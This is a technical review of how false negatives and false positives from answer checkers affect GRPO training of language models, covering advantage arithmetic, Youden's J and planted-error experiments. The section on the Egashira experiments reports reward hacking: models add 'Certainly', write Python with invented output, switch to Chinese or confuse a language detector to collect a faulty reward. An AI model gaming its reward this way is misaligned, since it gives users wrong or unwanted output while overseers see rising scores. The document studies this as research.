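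Model judges can be too lenient or too strict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared o3 with three rule-based checkers and found it the most permissive, because it gave credit for sets that were only partly correct. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on about 4,000 difficult science and mathematics questions labelled by human experts, and some judges failed to recognise many correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 92% of the correct mathematics responses when limited to eight tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), but only 48% when it could write up to 4,000 tokens.

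That model is far smaller than the judges in the two audits, so its errors are weak evidence about theirs. The result does show that a judge's settings can matter a great deal. Even the experts sometimes disagreed with each other. Li and colleagues report agreement scores between 0.88 and 0.92.

Labels from a good model are therefore strong evidence that checkers reject many answers that match the reference, but weaker evidence of differences of one or two points between checkers. They also don't show that the reference answer was right, because GPT-4o was told to compare the answers, not to solve the question.

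### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong and the policy's answer is right, the checker and any judge that relies on the reference both reject the response, and the audit counts a correct answer as wrong. If the policy makes the same mistake as the dataset, the audit counts a wrong answer as correct. In both cases the checker appears to have worked properly. The two judges in *TinyV* flagged three questions with wrong reference answers, but their instructions did not require them to solve every problem independently.

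Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked answers to DeepScaleR problems that an earlier study had labelled incorrect. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and Math-Verify and GPT-5 then compared the supposedly incorrect answers with the list. They removed 16.4% of the dataset because the answers were correct or matched another valid answer.

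The reference answer was incomplete in 9.0% of the dataset, for example because a problem had several valid answers and only one was stored. If all of these cases were among those removed, the other 7.4 points came from failures to recognise equivalent answers. Better parsing can help a checker recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar notation, but not a valid answer that isn't equivalent to the stored one. Zhu and Kang think engineering can often fix checker errors, and they consider faulty annotations the more persistent problem.

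The 16.4% figure could be too high or too low. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, which would inflate it. The team accepted this risk because it wanted a dataset with no correct answers left in it. But when Zhu and Kang first inspected 20 random examples by hand, they found that 8 were correct. If the true share were 16.4%, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding 8 or more, so the automated search may have missed some correct answers.

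Developers can filter out doubtful references before training, though imperfectly. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics questions, found wrong and inconsistent answer keys in its training data. A larger model attempted each question, then made sixteen attempts at those that remained unresolved. The filter accepted a question if a judge model matched any attempt to the key. This catches many wrong keys, but it also flags questions that the larger model can't solve and questions whose correct answers the judge fails to recognise. A wrong key can still pass if one of the sixteen attempts makes the same mistake.

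## What a wrongly rejected answer does to the training update

GRPO turns a group's rewards into advantages with one formula. If the policy writes G rollouts for a question and they earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (sd(r) + ε)

where sd is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The further A_i is from zero, the more strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the rollout's probability. A false negative changes the advantage of the rejected rollout and also, through the mean and the standard deviation, the advantages of all the others.

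### A group of eight rollouts

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, and six answers are correct. With a perfect checker the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. If the checker rejects three of the correct answers, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation becomes 0.484.

| Rollouts | Perfect checker | Three correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
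| Correct and accepted | 6 at +0.58 | 3 at +1.29 |
| Correct but rejected | none | 3 at −0.77 |
| Wrong | 2 at −1.73 | 2 at −0.77 |

The rejected correct answers now get the same advantage as the wrong ones. The penalty for wrong answers falls to less than half its former size, and the three accepted answers get more than twice their former boost. The total advantage of the six correct rollouts falls from 3.46 to 1.55, so the group still favours correct answers, but only 45% as strongly.

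GRPO applies the advantage to the whole response, so rejecting an answer also makes the working that led to it less likely. If all six correct rollouts used the same method, the update still makes that method more likely, because the three accepted rollouts raise its probability more than the three rejected ones lower it. But if the policy reached fractions by algebra and decimals by numerical calculation, a checker that rejects decimals would make numerical calculation less likely.

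These penalties matter because a model can learn from penalties alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, three models trained only by penalising their incorrect responses often matched or beat models trained with full GRPO.

### Groups with no signal, and groups that should have none

On a hard question, perhaps only one of the eight rollouts is correct. A perfect checker gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the group gives no signal. (Many training runs also penalise the policy for drifting away from its starting point, and that penalty still acts.)

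Xu and colleagues measured this loss in their training runs on difficult questions. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions in a batch. When language models rechecked the responses, that figure fell to 35%.

On an easy question, a wrong rejection can instead create an update where there should be none. If all eight rollouts are correct and the checker accepts them all, the advantages are again 0, which is harmless because the policy has nothing to learn. If the checker rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which all rewards are equal, but they would keep this one because its rewards differ.

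If a checker wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers and its errors were independent, 57% of all-correct groups of eight would contain at least one rejection. In practice errors cluster, so fewer groups are affected, but those groups lose more answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group, based on 24,998 groups of eight responses written by a small Qwen model. The correlation was 0.47 for fractions and 0.59 for miscellaneous symbolic expressions, but about zero for answers with units in words. Human labels cover only 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 responses, so these figures must rest mostly on some automatic estimate of which answers were correct.

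Xin also recalculated the advantages under different checkers, which needs no labels. The average reward was 0.247 with an exact string match and 0.263 with a flexible checker that reads fractions and percentages, so the two disagreed on at least 1.6% of responses. Only 0.18% of responses had a positive advantage under one checker and a negative one under the other. In the other disagreements, one of the checkers must have given all eight rollouts in the group the same reward, which leaves no training signal. This happened in 67.0% of groups with exact matching and 64.8% with the flexible checker. For this fairly weak policy, strict matching seems to have erased the signal more often than it reversed it.

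### Random errors and Youden's J

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how much random grading errors slow training when every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted.

Write FN for the false-negative rate and FP for the false-positive rate. A correct rollout earns an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

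J = 1 − FN − FP

which is Youden's J, a measure that the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Subtracting the group's mean lowers both averages equally and leaves the difference alone. Dividing by the standard deviation σ rescales it, so the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. In the group of eight, the checker rejected half of the correct answers, so J is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5/0.484 = 1.03. With the perfect checker it was 1/0.433 = 2.31.

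The next step is to turn this gap into a change in the policy. Let p be the probability that a rollout is wrong, and let a single adjustable number z control it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update lowers z by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) × J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gives some right and some wrong answers, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the policy has no reason to move either way. If J is below 0, the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and the policy gets worse until it is always wrong.

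Answer-matching checkers are far from that boundary. The rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi cite has 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, so its J is 0.896. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, the checkers accepted 90.5% of correct mathematics answers on average, with a precision of about 99%. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, checkers with those averages would accept about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which gives a J of 0.87. Even the checker that rejected 65% of correct science answers has a J of about 0.35 if its false positives are negligible.

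A checker that never accepts a wrong answer has J = 1 − FN, which cannot be negative and reaches 0 only if the checker rejects everything. Random false negatives alone can therefore slow or stop learning, but they cannot reverse it.

Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends. For example, they say training takes roughly twice as long when J is 0.5. (Their printed formula makes the noisy run faster by a factor of 1/J, which contradicts the example and must be a slip.) But J alone understates the delay, because errors also change σ. The table, calculated from the equation above, shows how fast the probability of a wrong answer falls when J is 0.896, compared with a perfect checker at the same accuracy.

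| Accuracy of the policy | Speed relative to a perfect checker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 28% |

When the policy is nearly always right and the checker is perfect, almost all rewards are 1 and their standard deviation σ is tiny, so dividing by σ greatly magnifies the signal from the rare wrong answer. If the checker produces false negatives by rejecting correct answers, the rewards keep varying however good the policy gets, and this magnification disappears. Late in training, cutting the error rate to a tenth requires multiplying the number of training steps by about three with a perfect checker, and by ten with random false negatives.

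The "fate" half of the slogan also assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull back toward the starting model. A lower J weakens only the push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy and further training doesn't raise it. The derivation also uses long-run averages in place of each group's own mean and standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi add that scaling by J is exact only for versions of GRPO that subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

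Experiments with deliberately added random errors broadly agree with the theory. For instance, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that in coding runs with the false-positive rate held at 5%, raising the false-negative rate from 5% to 50% left the peak reward at about 0.89.

### When the checker accepts one way of writing and rejects another

Real checkers reject correct answers in predictable ways, not at random. If the reference answer is 1/2, a string matcher rejects 0.5 every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as systematic if it depends on the question and the response in this way. A policy can learn to avoid systematic errors, as the paper points out, but it can't avoid random ones.

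Rejecting a correct answer breaks the assumption, used in deriving J, that all correct answers get the same average advantage. Suppose the policy writes 1/2 in 30% of rollouts, 0.5 in another 30%, and a wrong answer in the remaining 40%, and the matcher accepts only 1/2. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.458, so 1/2 gets an advantage of +1.53, while 0.5 and the wrong answers both get −0.65. The update therefore shifts probability towards 1/2 and away from 0.5, although both are correct.

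Suppose that training continues until the policy writes 1/2 in 72% of rollouts, and that decimals and wrong answers have shrunk in proportion.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 1/2 (accepted) | 30% | 72% |
| Writes 0.5 (rejected) | 30% | 12% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 16% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 84% |
| Average reward | 30% | 72% |
| False-negative rate | 50% | 14% |

The false-negative rate has dropped from 50% to 14%, and J has risen from 0.5 to 0.86, without any change to the checker. Systematic false negatives of this kind are partly self-correcting, unlike random ones. Egashira and colleagues saw the same effect when they deliberately introduced a format error in training. The policy stopped using the rejected format and then caught up with a run that had a perfect checker.

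While the correction lasts, part of each update changes how the policy writes instead of improving its accuracy. In the example, the average reward rises by 42 points while true accuracy rises by only 24.

Accuracy can even fall for a while. Proportional shrinking is a simplification, and in the more detailed equations that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO, common responses lose probability faster than rare ones with the same advantage. Suppose a policy gives 85% decimals (correct but rejected), 5% fractions (accepted) and 10% wrong answers. At first, only about 58% of the probability that decimals lose goes to fractions, and the other 42% goes to wrong answers. Fractions keep growing and eventually dominate, so the drop in accuracy is temporary if training runs long enough. However, the equations treat each kind of response as separately adjustable, which is not true of a real network.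 A real network may learn a general habit of writing fractions from other questions, and then the switch could reduce accuracy much less.

### When the policy cannot adapt

A policy can move to an accepted form only if it sometimes writes one. If it does so in 1% of correct rollouts, and all its rollouts are correct, a group of eight contains at least one accepted answer about 8% of the time. The other 92% give no signal. When a group contains a single accepted answer, that answer gets the maximum advantage of +2.65, so even a rare form can eventually become common. A form that the policy never writes can't, because, as Rad and colleagues note, this kind of training only reweights responses that the policy already produces. Egashira and colleagues likewise note that if a checker rejects every answer from some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there, and training on that domain can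 at best plateau.

Some reference answers have a form that practically no one would write. In one example from the datasets that Xu and colleagues audited, the question asks which clock shows the correct time more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The model wrote "stopped", but the stored answer is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often." In another of their examples, the stored answer is a full sentence that gives the rents of two types of hotel room, while the model gave the two amounts with short labels. A string matcher would reward a policy only if it reproduced the stored sentence word for word, and learning to do that would not help it answer any other question.

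Inconsistent reference answers cause a different problem. One question in the collection asks how long two people need to finish a job together. The stored answer is 6.46, and the checker rejected the exact value, 84/13 days. But on the question whose stored answer is 600/7, the checker rejected the rounded 85.71. A policy that learns either to always round or to always leave fractions will lose the reward on one of these questions. Unless the wording of a question indicates the expected form, some false negatives will remain however long training lasts. If 80% of the stored answers were fractions and 20% were decimals, a policy that always wrote fractions would have a false-negative rate of 20% under string matching.

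So the same false-negative rate at the start of training can have different effects depending on its cause. If correct answers are rejected because of a habit like writing `\dfrac` for `\frac`, the policy can probably drop the habit, but it has nothing to learn from rejections caused by badly phrased or inconsistent reference answers.

### A theorem that false negatives slow learning

Xu and colleagues also tried to prove that false negatives slow training at every step. They define a step's learnability as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the policy before the step and the policy after it. Their theorem is that learnability is always greater in a run with true rewards than in a run whose checker produces false negatives.

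The proof in the 2025 version of the paper starts from a known formula for GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In this formula, the learnability of a step depends on only two changing quantities, the success rates at that step and the one before. Xu and colleagues argue that learnability grows when both success rates rise by the same amount. The run with true rewards has higher success rates, so it must take bigger steps.

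But the proof assumes much of what it is meant to show. It relies on a lemma that the success rate is higher at every step in the run with true rewards, which Xu and colleagues present as following from the definition of a false negative. That would be right if both checkers graded the same policy. Here each checker grades a different policy with its own training history, so the lemma amounts to assuming that the run with false negatives never catches up. It could catch up if its policy switched completely to the accepted form.

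The proof also requires the two runs to improve by equal amounts, in which case false negatives do not slow the rise in success. Suppose the success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55 with true rewards and from 0.40 to 0.42 with false negatives. The proof subtracts the later gap, 0.13, from both success rates of the first run to get those of the second. This gives the correct later rate, 0.42, but an earlier rate of 0.37 instead of 0.40.

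Xu and colleagues also make an algebraic error when they differentiate a product, leaving out the terms with second derivatives. Above a success rate of 75%, those terms are negative, and they outweigh the remaining terms when the drift penalty is as small as the one in their training runs. The quantity that the proof needs to be increasing is then decreasing. These errors don't show that the theorem is false, but they mean the proof doesn't establish it.

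Even a sound proof would cover only the size of an update, not its direction. In the group of eight correct answers with one wrongly rejected, the faulty checker changes the policy and the perfect checker does not. By this definition, the faulty checker gives greater learnability, although it only trains the model to avoid a correct answer. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the success rate keeps rising in the run with true rewards.

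For random errors, the derivation from J supports the same conclusion without assuming that one run stays ahead. No comparable theory exists for errors that depend on the response. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for errors that a policy can exploit the largest gap in the field.

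## Experiments that plant errors in the reward

No theory covers errors that depend on the response, so the best evidence on them comes from experiments. Researchers take a task with a reliable check, corrupt some of the check's results, and train a policy on the corrupted rewards. They use the original check to measure the policy's true accuracy and the exact error rates of the corrupted rewards throughout training.

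### Rejecting a common LaTeX marker

Egashira and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the problem of answer format. They trained two base models (models without instruction training), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of 500 training steps, the model answered 64 new questions four times each. With an accurate checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to roughly 90%.

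One corrupted checker rejected a correct answer whenever the response contained `\[`, the LaTeX command that opens a displayed equation. Egashira and colleagues picked this marker because it was the most common formatting pattern in training with the uncorrupted checker. Another rejected correct answers in responses without the marker. Others made random errors or accepted certain wrong answers. After training, each model answered 500 new questions 16 times, and the uncorrupted checker graded the responses.

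| Error planted during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response lacks `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
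| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker rejected `\[`, accuracy was at first lower than with the sound checker, because the models had to learn to stop writing the marker. After that, their correct answers were rewarded and both models caught up to within half a point. Random rejections were worse for OLMo, which lost 4.3 points at a rejection rate of 20% and 13.5 points at 50%. This fits the theory, since a policy can't avoid random errors by changing how it writes.

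Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false negatives delay training but leave final performance similar. This fits Qwen, which lost at most 1.5 points to any kind of false negative, but not OLMo, which finished 13.5 points down in one case and 8.9 points down in another.

OLMo may just have needed more training time. According to the equation for random errors, rejecting half of the correct answers cuts the speed of learning to about 41% of its error-free level once a policy is 80% accurate. The learning rate also shrank over the 500 steps on a cosine schedule, so a run that fell behind had to catch up with ever smaller updates. When the team trained the larger OLMo3-32B for only 250 steps, the delayed runs finished further behind the clean one, as expected if they were learning more slowly. This evidence is consistent with slower learning, but it doesn't rule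 out a permanent loss.

The 8.9-point loss is harder to explain. It came from the checker that required `\[`, and keeping a common marker should be easier for a policy to learn than dropping it. Egashira and colleagues don't discuss this result. They repeated their main experiments with three random seeds and found the same overall patterns, but the accuracy table gives a single figure for each setting, so the loss could partly reflect an unlucky run.

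### Rejecting answers in English

In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English. The false-negative rate began close to 100% and then fell quickly. Accuracy rose after a longer delay than with the LaTeX marker.

Learning could start because the detector misclassified a few correct responses, which were then rewarded. Early on, about 50 of the 256 responses at each step were correct. If the detector misclassified one in fifty of those, one response per step would earn a reward, and a single rewarded response in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.73.

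Qwen got around the planted error by learning to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English words but repeated them in a way that confused the language detector. Both got better at arithmetic, so the accuracy curve shows only a delay. It doesn't show that the false negatives also led both models to pick up a habit that no user would want and that the reward kept reinforcing.

An enforced writing habit can also keep a model from exploiting other errors in the reward. Egashira and colleagues combined the English rule with a checker that accepted any response containing "Certainly", and the English rule took priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped producing the English word, and the only harm was a delay. OLMo collapsed completely under the same two rules.

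### The contrast with false positives

Planted false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted answers within a set relative error, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50. In most groups, all responses then received the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving well below that of the clean run.

When "Certainly" earned the reward, the models mostly added the word to valid reasoning, then stopped improving for the same reason. When "python" earned it, they wrote something like a Python program and made up its output. They couldn't run the code, so this habit also produced wrong answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

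A systematic false negative discourages one form of correct answer but leaves others that the policy can still learn. Systematic false positives reward the policy for wrong answers, so training does nothing to discourage them. Random errors don't follow this pattern, since OLMo did better when the checker accepted a random half of its wrong answers than when it rejected a random half of its correct ones.

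### Flipping rewards at random

Most other researchers have planted random errors, usually by flipping rewards so that a correct response earns 0 and a wrong one earns 1. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for all responses to some of the questions. In the figures that Gupta and Joshi list, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, versus 75.85% with no flips. With 50% flipped, it learned nothing, as expected when J is 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

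Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. As they predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training ended after two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report the results at J = 0.3 as 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

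Gupta and Joshi infer that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. The OLMo results suggest the opposite, and the equation for random errors may explain why. The table shows the predicted speed of learning, relative to a perfect checker, for two checkers, each with a J of 0.5.

| Accuracy of the policy | Rejects half of correct answers | Accepts half of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
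| 10% | 69% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 69% |

Errors on the more common kind of response, whether that is right or wrong answers, matter most because they add the most variation to the rewards. Rad's policy was wrong about 80% of the time, so false positives should have hurt it more. OLMo was right most of the time late in training, so false negatives should have hurt it more. Qwen3-1.7B was also accurate by the end, but false positives hurt it slightly more, which doesn't fit this explanation.

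### Whole groups and single responses

The effect of planted errors depends on how they are grouped as well as how often they occur. For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored it on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they flipped the results for all 16 responses to a question at once.

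| Share of groups flipped | Average reward late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The losses look negligible up to 20%, although the uncertainty is larger than the measured difference. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

Flipping 10% of individual responses did more harm than flipping 10% of whole groups. Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual flips and to 0.891 with group flips. GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, showed a similar difference. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

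The way advantages are calculated probably explains this result. If every reward in a group flips, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. At a rate of 10%, nine in ten groups push the policy the right way and one pushes it the wrong way, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. If the rewards of individual responses flip at the same rate, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one error, and the errors raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With right-or-wrong rewards, this leaves 62% of the signal when the policy is 90% accurate and 26% when it is 99% accurate.

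The same reasoning undercuts the study's reassuring result that the peak reward barely changed as the false-negative rate rose from 5% to 50%. In those runs, a false negative removed the credit for passed tests from all 16 responses in a group at once. Unless some responses had incurred a separate format penalty, their rewards were then equal and the group had no effect on the policy. A checker that rejects 0.5 but accepts 1/2 gives correct responses in the same group different rewards, so training favours some of them over others. Plesner and colleagues warn that their design can't separate the effects of false negatives and false positives.

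### Losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses. They flipped the rewards of individual responses to mathematics questions and trained five small models with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the models' final accuracy with true rewards and at two levels of noise.

| Model and test set | No errors | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives |
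|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Llama-3.2-3B lost the least, 0.2 points, at the higher noise level in the table. Llama-3.2-1B lost the most, 30.7 points, with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, which leaves a J of only 0.1. The often-quoted range therefore mixes different amounts of noise, but losses varied from 0.2 to 27.4 points even at the same J of 0.3.

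Some of that spread is probably chance. Llama-3.2-3B did better with more noise than with less. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on noisy rewards with a mathematical correction, and it reached 71.0%, 5.3 points above its score with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, a restraint that helps a model generalise. An unusually low score in the run with perfect rewards would explain the result just as well, and the experiments used only one random seed.

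The results tables also omit the models' scores before training. Slower learning can leave a model near its starting score but not below it, so without those scores readers can't tell how much of Qwen3-4B's 27-point deficit is missed improvement and how much is damage.

### Why some results look harmless and others destructive

The titles of these papers differ more than their results, which show losses of about the same size with different models and different errors. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, and they count this as evidence that training tolerates noise. Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive, and their model lost a little over 3 points on the same test when half of its reference answers were wrong.

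The length of training explains some of the real differences that remain. The claim that random errors affect only the rate of learning depends on unlimited training time, but El Mansouri and colleagues stopped after ten passes through the data. With a J of 0.3 and no division by the standard deviation, learning should take about 3.3 times as many steps as with a perfect checker, so a model stopped at the same point would score lower.

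Gupta and Joshi also point to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which El Mansouri and colleagues used and Plesner and colleagues did not. With this penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, but El Mansouri and colleagues' formula implies a tiny effect at the penalty strength they used. For a question that the starting model answers correctly 10% of the time, the formula gives a final success rate above 99.99% even when J is 0.1. If the penalty works in the experiments as it does in the formula, it can't explain losses of 10 or 20 points.

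Unstable updates are a more plausible explanation. GRPO normally uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability too far in one update, but El Mansouri and colleagues had switched it off. In a short follow-up with Llama-3.2-1B, standard clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points at each of three noise levels. They did not test clipping with noise-free rewards, so it may have helped training in general rather than specifically against noise.

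The effect of planted errors also depends on the model, but neither Llama nor Qwen models consistently do better. Lv's Llama model collapsed while the Qwen model did well, but among El Mansouri's five models at a J of 0.3, a Llama model lost the least and a Qwen model lost the most. Llama-3.1-8B may be fragile even without planted errors. When Plesner and colleagues trained it on clean rewards for code, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

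Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Mirage or Method?*. They find that inaccurate rewards do little harm mainly when the model could already solve many of the test problems given several attempts. Training then only has to bring out an existing skill, which takes less information than teaching a new one. Standard training with accurate rewards also worked on tasks where the model was weak.

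Heavy reliance on Qwen models limits how far the reassuring results generalise. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that train a policy, 44 of which use a Qwen model. They also cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model already trained on a benchmark's problems may score well on it after reinforcement learning with almost any reward. Lv used a different Qwen2.5 model, so the test gives reason to suspect that earlier exposure affected the 72% result but does not show that it did.

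### Wrong answers that the model already believes

Zhu and Kang planted errors in the reference answers rather than in the verdicts. They collected apparent mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems, removed those that were actually correct, and trained the same model with the remaining 12,769 as reference answers. Accuracy was lower than with clean training by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting something in a box.

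The loss rose steadily with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

A wrong reference answer rewards one particular mistake, whereas a random flip of a question's rewards favours all wrong answers equally and so doesn't teach any single one. When the reference is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer to that question, so its false-negative rate there is 100% and J can't be above 0. If the model already tends to make the rewarded mistake, it earns the reward easily and becomes more likely to repeat it. Average reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the right ones.

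When the references were random integers instead, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Five algorithms that other researchers had proposed to stabilise training or correct noisy rewards did not help when half of the references were the model's own wrong answers.

These results provide little evidence about false negatives caused by notation. A checker that rejects 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2 withholds the reward from a correct answer, but it doesn't reward a wrong one, and it still accepts the fraction. The closest naturally occurring counterpart to Zhu and Kang's experiment is a faulty answer key.

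### How natural errors differ from planted ones

When a real checker rejects a correct answer, the rejection depends on the reference answer as well as on the response. In the planted experiment, Egashira's models could avoid the penalty permanently by dropping `\[` from every response, and each sum had an obvious final form, a decimal number. Reference answers in a mixed mathematics dataset are less consistent, so the models' quick recovery is probably the best case. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can have several interacting faults that can depend on the question.

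Natural errors also persist from one round of training to the next, but Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a question came up. They state that their experiments don't cover answers that a checker always misjudges.

The planted error rates were also often higher than natural ones. Rule-based checkers reject about 10% of correct mathematics answers, while many of the planted rates were 20% to 50%. If the rate were the only difference, natural errors in mathematics should do less harm than these experiments suggest. The planted rates are realistic for general science questions, where checkers reject 42% to 65% of correct answers, but none of these studies planted format errors in such questions.

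Researchers can avoid the mismatch by repairing natural errors instead of planting artificial ones. Zhu and Kang did this with 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, correcting annotation errors in 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

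## Training runs that repair or replace the rule-based checker

Experiments with planted errors show how a given kind of mistake can affect training, but not how much a real checker's mistakes harm it. To measure that harm, researchers train the same model twice on the same questions and change only how they assign the rewards. One run uses a rule-based checker, and the other uses a model-based verifier, a language model that judges whether a response agrees with the reference answer. If the model trained with the verifier ends up more accurate, the difference is an estimate of how much the rules' false negatives lowered accuracy, as long as the verifier doesn't add serious errors of its own.

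Many of these experiments use a hybrid verifier, which applies the rules first and then uses a model to check only the responses they reject. The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, so there is little reason to recheck the answers they accept.

### Adding a model after the rules

Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR questions. In one run, Math-Verify alone determined the reward. In a second, they passed the answers Math-Verify rejected to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that had not been specially trained as a verifier. In a third, they passed the rejected answers to general-verifier, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained to verify answers.

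| Test | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid, untrained model | Hybrid, general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 37.5% | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 42.2% | 42.5% | 40.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3% | 15.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 36.9% | 62.3% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Mean | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

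The rule-based checker alone raised the mean by 14.0 points and the first hybrid raised it by 16.3, so the rules accounted for about 86% of the improvement. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time to gain the other 2.3 points. Huang and colleagues report that the gap did not close during training, which suggests that false negatives did more than delay learning.

Lenient grading probably doesn't explain the gain. The team built its test script on the Qwen developers' evaluation code, which also grades by rules. The policy trained on rules alone had been rewarded for writing answers that this kind of code accepts, so the grading should have favoured it, if anything.

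On its own, the small model recognised only 77% of the correct answers among stored responses to DeepScaleR questions, because it tends to overthink simple cases. When it was used as a second check, the share of correct answers that the system rejected fell from 6.5% to 3.2%.

After training on the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset, the mean score was 58.7% with rules alone and 60.6% with general-verifier as the second check. The differences on individual tests were erratic. For example, the Minerva score with general-verifier was 5.5 points higher than with rules alone after training on DeepScaleR, but 3.3 points lower after training on Skywork-OR1.

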